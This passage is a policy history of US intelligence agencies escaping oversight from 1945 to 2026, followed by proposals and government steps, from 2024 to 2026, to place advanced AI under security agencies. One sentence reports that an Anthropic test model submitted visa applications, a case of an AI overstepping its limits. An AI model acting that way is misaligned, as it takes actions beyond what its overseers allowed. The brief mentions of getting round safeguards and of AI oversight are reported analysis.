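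Kamel's statement could not have settled the question in 2003. He had left Iraq more than seven years earlier, and no inspectors were in the country between December 1998 and November 2002. He had also misled Ekéus about his own role. But the American officials were citing him as an authority on Iraqi deception, and his account of the destruction was at least as relevant to their case as the VX admission. Governments that found him credible about the VX should also have told their audiences what he said about the destruction.

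In the same interview, Kamel described Khidir Hamza, who had once worked under him, as "a professional liar" who had been useless in the nuclear program. Kamel may have held a grudge. By 2002 Hamza was living in the United States and had become a prominent witness for the claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program.

### What Duelfer found

The Iraq Survey Group looked for the weapons for more than a year after the invasion. Duelfer reported in 2004 that Iraq had had no chemical or biological weapons in March 2003 and had not been trying to restart its nuclear program, according to RFE/RL. He could not rule out that a few old weapons remained. His team found that since 1991 Iraq had done no work on nuclear weapons design and its ability to rebuild the program had steadily decayed.

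The team also concluded that Saddam wanted to end sanctions while preserving the ability to resume the weapons programs. Some evidence supports this. He told officials to keep the nuclear scientists employed and prevent key people from leaving, and his secretary recalled an instruction to "keep the brains of Iraq's scientists fresh". Two scientists remembered Kamel telling a large audience in 1993 that the programs would resume and expand when the inspectors left.

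Most of the evidence about Saddam's intentions comes from former officials, many of them in American custody. Aziz thought Saddam would have restarted the nuclear program first and could have had some weapons capability within two years of the end of sanctions. Jafar expected something similar but had never heard Saddam say so explicitly, and he thought Iraq's only preparation had been to retain the scientists. The minister who eventually took over Kamel's industries said Saddam's decision would depend on whether the Security Council kept its promise to pursue a Middle East free of such weapons. No written plan for a revival has come to light.

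A January 2006 CIA review, published by the National Security Archive, faulted the agency's analysts for failing to see events from the viewpoint of "a paranoid dictatorship". The analysts had taken concealment as evidence that Iraq still had something to hide. The guards and sealed buildings were real, but Saddam's security services would have kept strangers out of the palaces whether or not there were weapons inside.

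## US intelligence agencies and the limits of oversight, 1945–2026

No independent court or legislature oversaw the security services of Stalin, Mao or Saddam Hussein, and Pakistan's parliament avoids questioning its army about the bomb. American intelligence agencies answer to judges and an elected Congress, but they still ran illegal or legally doubtful programs in secret, some for decades. These agencies did far less harm than Beria's ministries, and Congress and the courts usually changed the rules once the programs became public. Oversight, meaning review of an agency by people it does not control, has therefore worked in the United States, but often late.

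### Five hidden programs

The table counts from each program's start to the first public account that established what the agency was doing.

| Program | What the agency did | Started | Exposed | Years hidden | Who exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAMROCK (NSA and its predecessors) | Copied international telegrams | 1945 | 1975 | 30 | Senate investigators and reporters |
| MKULTRA (CIA) | Tested LSD and other drugs, partly on people who did not know it | 1953 | 1975 | 22 | A presidential commission and Senate investigators |
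| COINTELPRO (FBI) | Tried to discredit and break up political groups | 1956 | 1971 | 15 | Burglars who mailed stolen FBI files to newspapers |
| Warrantless surveillance (NSA) | Intercepted Americans' international calls and emails without court orders | 2001 | 2005 | 4 | *New York Times* reporters, from government sources |
| Bulk phone records (NSA) | Collected records of who called whom, and when | 2001 | 2013 | Almost 12 | Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, through the press |

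The last date is debatable, since *USA Today* described the collection of phone records in 2006, but the government never confirmed that report.

The National Security Agency (NSA), founded in 1952, intercepts foreign communications. According to the Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports* (1976), the NSA and its military predecessors obtained copies of many international telegrams from three telegraph companies between August 1945 and May 1975. By the end, analysts were reviewing about 150,000 messages a month. The CIA's drug tests led to at least one death. Frank Olson, an Army scientist, fell from a hotel window in November 1953, days after a CIA officer slipped LSD into his drink. In 1964 the FBI, which was trying to destroy Martin Luther King Jr.'s reputation, mailed him secret recordings of his private life with an anonymous letter that he read as urging him to kill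 himself.

Routine oversight uncovered none of the five. Even the official inquiries of 1975 began because the *New York Times* had reported that the CIA was spying on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War. But the table can't show how often oversight succeeds, because it would not include a program that a committee quietly stopped.

### What Congress built after 1975

In January 1975 the Senate set up a committee under Frank Church of Idaho to investigate the intelligence agencies. In *Unlucky SHAMROCK*, Snider recalls that he was 30 when he and one colleague were assigned to investigate the NSA. Their first lead to SHAMROCK, the NSA program that collected telegrams, was a mention in CIA files of an office in New York. The NSA's retired deputy director eventually explained the program to Snider. The Defense Secretary ended it that May, as the investigators were starting to ask questions.

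The Church Committee also found that the NSA had no charter in law and that its duties came entirely from executive directives. On 7 October Attorney General Edward Levi asked Church, on the President's behalf, to postpone hearings on the agency, but Church opened them in public three weeks later.

The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House did so the next year. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which set up a special court to approve wiretaps against spies and terrorists. The government generally has to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). The court normally hears only the government's side.

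Critics call the FISA court a rubber stamp because it had rejected 11 of more than 33,900 applications by the end of 2012. Its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, replied in 2013 that the court had required substantial changes to about a quarter of the applications it received over three months. Both figures are probably right. Because the court meets in secret and hears only the government, it can get weak applications corrected but has little chance of discovering false statements in an application.

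In 2016 and 2017 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog who also reports to Congress, later found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications. Locke Step points out in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, a newsletter that favors stricter surveillance rules, that an inspector could count the errors only because the law had forced the FBI to put its claims in writing, under oath.

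### How the programs after 2001 got around the rules

In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to bypass the FISA court. The White House told a few congressional leaders, much as the War Department had told a few about the Manhattan Project. Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney in 2003 that he could not evaluate the program, because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult anyone who was. He kept a sealed copy of the letter. Of the FISA court's judges, only the presiding judge knew what the NSA was doing.

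One Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo, wrote the early legal opinions approving the program, and the White House would not let the NSA's own general counsel read them. In March 2004 new officials at the department concluded that part of the program had no sound legal basis, and the acting attorney general refused to approve it. Bush renewed it anyway, then changed it when several senior officials prepared to resign. Lawyers inside the government could check the program, but skeptical ones did not see it for almost two and a half years.

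The bulk collection of phone records continued with the FISA court's approval from 2006. The law let the FBI demand business records that were "relevant" to an investigation, and the court accepted that almost everyone's call records were relevant. Its reasoning was secret, so nobody outside the government could challenge it.

In 2009 the court learned that the NSA had been breaking the program's rules. Every day the agency had compared new phone records against a list of almost 18,000 numbers, though it had the required grounds for suspicion for only about 2,000 of them. Judge Walton wrote that the privacy rules had never worked effectively, and for six months he made the agency seek approval for nearly every search. The public learned of this in 2013. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the law had never authorized the program, and Congress ended it.

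### Clapper's answer

On 12 March 2013, at a public hearing, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data at all on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir," and then "Not wittingly," although phone companies were sending the NSA their customers' call records every day.

Wyden knew Clapper's answer was wrong because he sat on the intelligence committee, and he had sent Clapper the question a day earlier. His staff asked Clapper's office afterward to correct the record, and it declined. Wyden could not contradict Clapper in public without revealing classified information, so the answer stood for twelve weeks, until *The Guardian* published a court order that Snowden had copied.

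Clapper first said he had given the "least untruthful" answer he could in public. He then wrote to the committee that his answer was "clearly erroneous" and that he had not been thinking of the phone records at all. These explanations are hard to reconcile, because in the first he was choosing his words to protect a secret and in the second he had forgotten it. Even refusing to answer would have been a hint, but officials often ask to answer in a closed session, and he had a day to prepare. Prosecutors never charged him, and he stayed in office until January 2017.

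The public and the rest of Congress were deceived. The committee's members had access to the truth, but those who knew it could not disclose it.

### The search of Senate computers

Agencies have also hindered investigators by destroying records. In 1973 the CIA's director, Richard Helms, ordered the MKULTRA files destroyed. About 20,000 pages survived because they were stored with financial papers, and the CIA found them only in 1977, after the Church Committee had finished. In 2005 a senior CIA officer had 92 videotapes of prisoner interrogations destroyed. When the press reported this two years later, the Senate intelligence committee began an inquiry that grew into a full study of the CIA's secret prisons, where interrogators had used torture, including waterboarding.

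The CIA insisted that the committee's staff work in a CIA building, on computers the agency supplied, with a separate drive for the committee's own work. Among more than six million pages, the staff found an internal CIA review that agreed with some of their harshest conclusions, which the agency officially disputed.

In January 2014 CIA employees searched a computer drive used by Senate Intelligence Committee staff to find out how the staff had obtained an internal CIA review. The agency's acting general counsel, who was named more than 1,600 times in the committee's study of CIA detention and interrogation, referred the staff to the Justice Department for possible prosecution. In a Senate speech that March, the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, accused the CIA of violating the separation of powers. CIA director John Brennan denied that the agency had hacked the Senate.

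In July the CIA's inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed the committee's drive, and that the referral was based on inaccurate information. Brennan apologized to Feinstein. The Justice Department prosecuted nobody, and a panel that Brennan appointed recommended no discipline. The committee published a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014. The full study, about 6,700 pages long, is still classified.

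The CIA's inspector general contradicted the agency's director, and the committee published its main findings. But the CIA controlled the building, the computers and the documents, so it could watch the people who were investigating it. A body overseeing a secret AI project would face the same problem if it could examine the models only on the project's own machines.

### Section 702 and the count of improper searches

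In 2008 Congress passed Section 702 of FISA, which Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) describes as retroactive legalization of the wiretapping that followed the attacks of September 2001. Section 702 lets the agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit their procedures to the FISA court, which can approve them for up to a year at a time. When a foreign target writes to an American, the American's messages enter the database too, and the FBI can search it for that American by name, phone number or email address without a warrant.

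Locke Step recounts an April 2022 opinion, unsealed a year later, in which the court said the FBI had made more than 278,000 of these searches improperly. The FBI had looked up people arrested during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, suspects in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign.

The FBI then tightened its procedures. After the changes, an audit found that 96% of searches followed the rules, a 14-point improvement on the audit before them, according to HSToday. In 2024 Congress required an FBI supervisor or lawyer to approve most searches for Americans in advance. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, an official fact sheet, gives the number of searches on Americans:

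- 119,383 in 2022
- 57,094 in 2023
- 5,518 in 2024
- 7,413 in 2025

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) found fewer improper FBI searches under Section 702. Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025) adds that the inspector general had examined only one year and could not say that the problems were "entirely in the past". He put compliance at 98.6%. At that rate, about a hundred of the 2025 searches would be improper.

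These numbers are the best evidence that American oversight can change what an agency does, but they leave out some searches. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, the FISA court ruled on 17 March 2026 that the agencies had used filters to narrow results to one American's messages without treating this as a search. Such searches needed no approval and left no record for auditors. The court ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters, and the Justice Department reportedly appealed.

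*Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (Laperruque, 2026) accuses the government of hiding its misuse of the program while claiming near-perfect compliance. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), which supports Section 702, says that the government now records and restricts each use of the FBI's filter as if it were several searches. That may be true only of the FBI's tool and not of other agencies' tools. Nobody has published how many searches the filters hid, so it is unclear how much of the apparent improvement is real. If they hid tens of thousands a year, most of it would disappear.

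### Oversight in 2025 and 2026

On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the one at the Defense Department, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. In September a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. The dismissals weakened the inspector general system, but it still partly worked. The Justice Department's inspector general was not among those dismissed, and that office published its review of FBI searches in October.

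Later that January the administration removed the Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews surveillance programs. In 2014 the board had reported that it could not find a single threat to the United States in which the bulk phone records made a concrete difference to an investigation. The removals left one of its five seats filled, by a Republican. According to The Record, the board then could not open or close projects, though its staff could continue work already approved.

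Two of the Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. Their case went to Walton, the judge who had criticized the NSA in 2009. He ruled in May 2025 that the firings were illegal, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended his order in July. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held in another case that presidents may fire members of independent agencies at will, according to Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*. LeBlanc and Felten's lawyer told the appeals court in November that Congress had meant this board to be independent, according to Mathur-Ashton's *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (2026). The Supreme Court's decision makes that argument hard to win.

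The depleted board issued a staff report on Section 702 in April 2026, warning that too few searches on Americans could leave threats undetected. In Nextgov/FCW's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026), Kia Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union dismissed the report as the product of a single member hostile to civil liberties. Even so, Wyden (2026) cited its figures showing that "sensitive" searches, which concern American journalists and political or religious organizations, had more than tripled in a year. He said the FBI would not explain why.

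Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, after the House rejected a short extension by 198 votes to 218. Democrats had refused to support it while Bill Pulte, a housing official, was acting director of national intelligence, and 19 Republicans opposed it because it did not require a warrant for searches on Americans, according to Locke Step. Collection continued because the law keeps existing court orders in force until they expire, in this case on 17 March 2027. KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reported that companies that refuse to comply risk fines of $250,000 a day.

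Trump made Jay Clayton director of national intelligence in July and head of a federal "Super Intelligence Force" in October. Clayton testified in November that Section 702's lapse had not substantially reduced collection. He still wanted a quick renewal in case companies stopped cooperating, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* The administration would prefer that the outgoing Congress act, because the Democrats who take control in January may demand warrants. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reported that it was still unclear on 18 November whether the renewal would go into the annual defense bill.

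Legislators are debating the renewal without a public copy of the court's March ruling. The law gave the administration until 13 September to release the ruling or a summary. Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff wrote on 26 October that it had done neither, and demanded the names of the officials responsible. Wyden also says that the government relies on a secret interpretation of Section 702 that affects Americans' privacy. In 2011 he gave a similar warning about the phone records, and Snowden's disclosures proved him right two years later.

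### What the agencies failed to guard

Security is the main argument for giving an intelligence agency custody of advanced AI. The agencies vet their staff, isolate their networks and hunt for spies, and no AI company can match them in all three. Even so, the agencies have lost some of their most valuable digital secrets.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the NSA. The group's identity and how it got the tools are still not publicly known. In April 2017 it released EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into computers running Windows. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, but many users had not installed it. In May attackers whom the American and British governments linked to North Korea used EternalBlue in WannaCry, a program that locked files for ransom and disrupted British hospitals. In June Russian military hackers used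 it in NotPetya, which the White House later estimated had caused $10 billion in damage.

In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing CIA hacking tools copied by Joshua Schulte, a programmer in the unit that made them. An internal CIA review found that staff had shared administrator passwords, and that the agency might never have noticed the theft if the thief had given the files to a foreign state instead of publishing them. The NSA contractor Harold Martin took home about 50 terabytes of data over some two decades before his arrest in 2016. He, Schulte and Snowden all had security clearances, as Klaus Fuchs had at Los Alamos.

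Stolen hacking tools resemble stolen model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because the owner still has the original and may not notice the theft. A stolen warhead, by contrast, would be missing from its depot. These losses show that theft would still be too likely to ignore if an agency held the weights. They don't show that companies would protect the weights better, since companies face the same foreign spies with less help.

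Snowden's case is harder to judge than the others. American officials estimated that he took about 1.5 million documents, though they were never sure of the number. Some of the documents described legitimate spying on foreign governments, and the NSA probably lost sources when they were published. But the leak also ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which the secret court, the committees and the inspectors general had allowed for years. The NSA then restricted what its system administrators could do alone, which makes both another theft and public exposure of the next illegal program less likely.

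## Proposals and steps to bring AGI under security agencies, 2024–2026

Between June 2024 and April 2025, three widely discussed American proposals predicted or urged a national project to build AGI, or the even more capable systems that supporters call superintelligence. No government has announced such a project. The Trump administration has instead involved the NSA, the director of national intelligence and the FBI in testing, guarding and policing models that private companies are still building.

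### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI until the company fired him, allegedly for leaking sensitive information. In June 2024 he published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. In one of them, *The Project*, he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading AI companies would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. He thought researchers might end up working for the military, but expected something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, with AI companies, cloud computing firms and the government forming a joint venture.

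The companies would therefore still do much of the building, as contractors did under Groves, and the government would take over most other powers. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. With help from the intelligence agencies, the project would vet them thoroughly, monitor them constantly and limit their freedom to leave, whereas staff at Los Alamos could quit. Aschenbrenner thinks that only the intelligence agencies could protect model weights if Chinese spies made stealing them their top priority.

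He also wants the government to hold command authority. He argues that a company head who controlled superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, whereas courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American military. He expects Congress to be involved, partly to provide checks and balances, but leaves the arrangements "for another day". That is a large gap, because the courts and committees he relies on would have to find out what was happening inside a secret site.

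Aschenbrenner presents all this mainly as a forecast, and he is not confident that a government project would be competent. He notes that the wartime government at first gave Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research and ignored a British report on the bomb for months. He expects companies to develop civilian uses after the most dangerous period, as Boeing used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner. By December 2026 the companies had not merged, but he had allowed until 2028 for the project to begin.

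### The commission and Gladstone

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a program to race to AGI and let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. The defense secretary would give AI equipment the highest priority rating in military procurement, so suppliers would have to fill those orders first. The commission did not say which agency should run the program. Its proposal resembled the 1961 Chinese order that gave the Second Ministry priority at factories, though the American program would pay companies under contract.

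Five months later, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who run the AI and national security consultancy Gladstone AI, published a more detailed investigation, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). They drew on interviews with more than 100 people, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals, researchers at AI companies and constitutional lawyers. They considered whether the government should nationalize the leading labs, put them under contract or work with them in some other way.

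Their main argument is about security. They write that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab, and that China may know more than the US government about what the labs can do. One former researcher told them that labs were trying to crack down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government. Another described a joke at one lab that it was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on all its work. Most of these witnesses are anonymous and the authors blacked out some passages, so readers can't check the strongest claims. The public evidence is narrower. It includes the cases of a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets for Chinese firms and of hackers who stole a Microsoft key that gave them access to customers' data.

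Harris and Harris want the project to begin with a new data center designed to be secure from the start, because so many parts of existing ones come from China. The project would work closely with offensive counterintelligence, meaning operations to disrupt rival countries' AI projects, and would use the intelligence from those operations to help decide what to build next. Neither Groves nor Beria had linked building and sabotage so closely. Groves's agents watched his own staff, and Beria's spies copied the American bomb without trying to stop the American project.

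Harris and Harris propose safeguards modeled on the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or group could use superintelligence unchecked. The American chain of command would not achieve this by itself, because it prevents anyone from launching a weapon without the President's order but lets the President give that order without anyone's agreement. Requiring several people to approve a decision would go beyond the nuclear model. Harris and Harris also want a way to pass the technology's economic benefits to ordinary Americans once that is safe, and they warn that nobody may be able to control superintelligence at all.

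### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to lead the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up scientific research with AI. The order called for a project "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", according to FedScoop. The department has institutional ties to the Manhattan Project, since it descends from the Atomic Energy Commission and still oversees Los Alamos.

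According to BNO News' *Trump signs order creating national "Genesis Mission" for AI research* (2025), the Department of Energy is to combine government supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one system, the American Science and Security Platform. Officials must choose a list of scientific problems for it, which may include biotechnology, energy and semiconductors. Universities and companies can take part if they meet federal security requirements. The article mentions no instruction to build AGI or take over a company's models.

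The mission could still matter to a later national project. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told the energy secretary to apply it to national security work and to support plans for new high-security computing facilities and a "test range" for AI. The Energy Department's laboratories were the first places to run leading AI models in classified settings, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide by Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices. A government that wanted to train its own models would already have the laboratories' sites, cleared staff and contracting experience.

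### The NSA's part

The June 2026 memorandum came in the same week as an executive order on AI and security. Both followed the April announcement of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic whose hacking ability alarmed officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called its abilities a "step function change" and summoned the heads of the largest banks on the day of the announcement.

Under the executive order, the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency develop a secret benchmark of how well models can hack. The NSA's director then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The government invites developers to share these models with it before release, but doesn't require them to. According to the Miami Herald, the White House described the pre-release tests as voluntary and limited to cybersecurity.

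The memorandum, known as NSPM-11, concerns the military and intelligence agencies. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that it calls for deeper partnerships with AI companies and directs agencies to protect leading models and data centers from foreign adversaries. Horizon explains that, under the memorandum, the NSA's AI Security Center may help willing companies vet their staff, test their defenses and harden their data centers, and may do security research with them that they couldn't do alone.

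This is the closest existing arrangement to what Aschenbrenner and the Harris brothers want, but the companies keep the weights and choose whether to accept the help. The director who decides which models are covered also commands US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. He therefore has reason both to warn people about a model that is good at hacking and to use it.

OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency should do the evaluations. The obvious candidate was the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already had voluntary testing agreements with the leading companies. Under the June order, the center is only consulted. Its predecessor had been the companies' main contact for testing under a Biden-era memorandum, which NSPM-11 replaced, according to ExecutiveGov. The NSA's advantage is its technical staff, while the cybersecurity agency that shares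 the work on the benchmark had lost about a third of its employees in a year.

The White House also stressed that agencies should not use AI for unlawful surveillance, but the effect of that limit depends on who decides what is lawful. After 2001, secret legal opinions had deemed the NSA's wiretapping lawful.

Later in June the Commerce Department went beyond voluntary cooperation and used export controls to restrict foreigners' access to a particular leading model. It had previously applied these controls mainly to chips and chipmaking machines. Horizon notes that the June documents had not mentioned export controls. The government could thus control who used a model without owning the weights or running the lab.

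### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The military began buying access to leading models well before these documents appeared. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The sharpest dispute of the following year was over who would set limits on military use of the models.

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted the right to use them for any lawful purpose and argued that a supplier should not veto military decisions. Officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct what companies produce. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant to keep dangerous suppliers out of military systems, and Trump told federal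 agencies to stop using its products. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at almost the same time.

Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the measures while the case continued, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation. When Kapitsa objected to Beria, he could only ask Stalin to release him, whereas Anthropic could go to court and keep its staff, its models and most of its customers. It still faced a serious commercial penalty for refusing, and a rival was ready to take its place.

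### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Five days earlier, he had ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" where the law allowed, so the name does not mean that the Force works on systems more capable than people. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* points out that Trump's post stated no authority for the group.

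The Force coordinates policy and does not develop models. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, its tasks are to coordinate federal work on AI, consult outside groups, and report on risks and opportunities within 120 days. It has three vice chairs:

- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief
- Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency
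- Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office

Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth are members and that former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice takes part from outside the government.

The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Counting from that day, its report is due around 12 February 2027. The report is to cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The charter also raises the question of whether the law should require labs to tell the government about breaches, hacking and attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

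According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, the meeting put Michael in charge of incident reporting, Kupor of critical infrastructure and Ferguson of law enforcement. The Pentagon will therefore design the system through which labs report their failures. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, will lead a study of the risks. The national cyber director and Clayton, an intelligence official, will oversee the White House accord of 29 September, in which six companies promised internal controls and outside audits.

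*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the leaders warned AI companies that late notification and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. But the White House said the meeting did not cover new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing.

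In October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about recent security incidents, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Its investigation was under way before Trump created the Force, so the Force did not give Ferguson this power. But Ferguson, who can legally compel the companies, now sits on the Force with the official who oversees the spy agencies.

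Clayton, a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, compares his approach to that of financial regulators, who worked out risk models with banks. Michael argues that without public confidence in the companies, "535 legislators" could write rules that kill the industry. The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* reported that on 4 November he promised the Force would publish, within a week or two, a list of the laws that already apply to AI labs.

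Democrats in Congress criticize the Force more for its weakness than for having an intelligence chief in charge. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that it lacked a lasting strategy backed by congressional authority, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only publicity. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI* focuses instead on the appointment, which it says gives the intelligence agencies a prominent place in AI policy. It also cites a Washington Post report that the agencies had sought a larger role in evaluating models.

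Both criticisms have some basis. The Force has no power of its own over the companies, and a president can dissolve it as easily as he created it. The reporting system may last longer. If labs get used to sending their incident reports to the Pentagon, a later administration would have to deliberately choose to move the reporting to a civilian agency.

### The Justice Department's task force

On 5 November 2026 the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force of its own, based on a memorandum of 13 October. According to National Law Review, it will organize the department's civil and criminal AI cases, keep its offices from working against each other, recommend enforcement priorities, and act as the main contact for Clayton's Force. It will also take over the work of an AI task force from January 2026, and write guidance on prosecutions and on what counts as good compliance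 by companies.

Its members include the FBI and the department's National Security Division, so this body has the clearest link to people who can investigate and arrest. Its stated targets are foreign states, criminal organizations, and individuals or companies that commit fraud or other crimes. It has asked prosecutors to notify it before they open an AI investigation, bring charges or settle a case.

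The memorandum does not appear to give the task force a veto, but National Law Review predicts that the notices will slow investigations and give companies' lawyers another office to approach. Early notice could also let political appointees discourage a case against a favored company, though there is no evidence that this has happened.

### Who would do what

The table compares the proposals with the American steps. In every step the government has actually taken, companies keep control of their own models.

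| Proposal or step | Who builds the models | Part of the security agencies and military | Are companies bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's Project, June 2024 | A joint venture of labs, cloud firms and government | Vet and monitor researchers, guard weights, hold command | In effect, once they merge |
| US-China commission, November 2024 | Companies under long federal contracts | Defense secretary gives AI supplies top priority | By contract and priority orders |
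| Gladstone AI, April 2025 | Left open, from contracts to nationalization | Counterintelligence works alongside the builders | Depends on the option |
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Energy Department combines existing models and computers | Security rules for partners | Only partners |
| Order and memorandum, June 2026 | Companies | NSA decides which models are covered and helps willing labs with security | No |
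| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Companies | Intelligence chief coordinates policy, Pentagon designs incident reporting | No, though the FTC and courts can act under existing law |
| Justice Department task force, November 2026 | Companies | FBI and prosecutors coordinate cases | Only by existing law |

### The new Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. When the new members take office in January 2027, they will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Force's report is due about six weeks later.

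The first effect will be on access to information. Democratic chairs will control the committees' subpoenas and hearings, and they plan to examine the companies' disclosure of safety incidents and federal agencies' use of AI for surveillance. They can call Clayton, Michael and Ferguson to testify. Until now, the administration could decide for itself how much to tell the public about the Force.

It is less clear who will lead this work. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, has not ruled out a special House committee on AI, but some incoming chairs are lobbying against it because it would take over part of their committees' jurisdiction. Members of both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. When an AI system malfunctions, caucus members plan to use their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out why.

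New laws will be harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so Democrats will need Republican support even if they are united. Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation. Trahan is reworking a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand incident reporting and require audits when companies use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. It would write incident reporting into law, whereas the Force has so far offered only protocols. A business group, Leadership Now Project, wants the government to be able to stop the release of catastrophically risky models. Congress could give that power to a civilian agency or to the NSA, and that choice may matter as much as whether it grants the power at all.

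### China's control of its AI companies

China has not announced a national AGI project either. Companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent build its leading models. The Communist Party has other ways to control these companies, but there is no public evidence that the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency, runs any of them.

Under China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, every organization and citizen must support state intelligence work and keep quiet about it. A company can't refuse publicly, as Anthropic did, or rely on an independent court to protect it. Since August 2023, companies have also had to pass a security assessment and register their models with the Cyberspace Administration before offering a chatbot to the public. The administration is also the office of a party commission that Xi Jinping chairs. The Ministry of Public Security,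 which runs the police, was one of the seven agencies that issued the rules.

The Chinese government also limits where some AI specialists can go. In 2025 American news outlets, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials were advising leading researchers not to visit the United States and that some DeepSeek employees had given up their passports. In April 2026 regulators publicly told Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, an AI company whose Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore. The authorities had reportedly already stopped two of the founders from leaving China. These measures are far milder than the isolation of Factory 221, but they also serve to keep people and their knowledge inside the country.

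The Pentagon lists Alibaba and Tencent as Chinese military companies, according to Lau and colleagues. The listing reflects an American judgment that the companies have close links with the army, but it does not show that officers direct their research. Harris and Harris suggest that about $250 billion in announced infrastructure spending, adjusted for Chinese prices, could be a first move toward a national superintelligence strategy. It could equally be ordinary industrial policy, since data centers serve many purposes.

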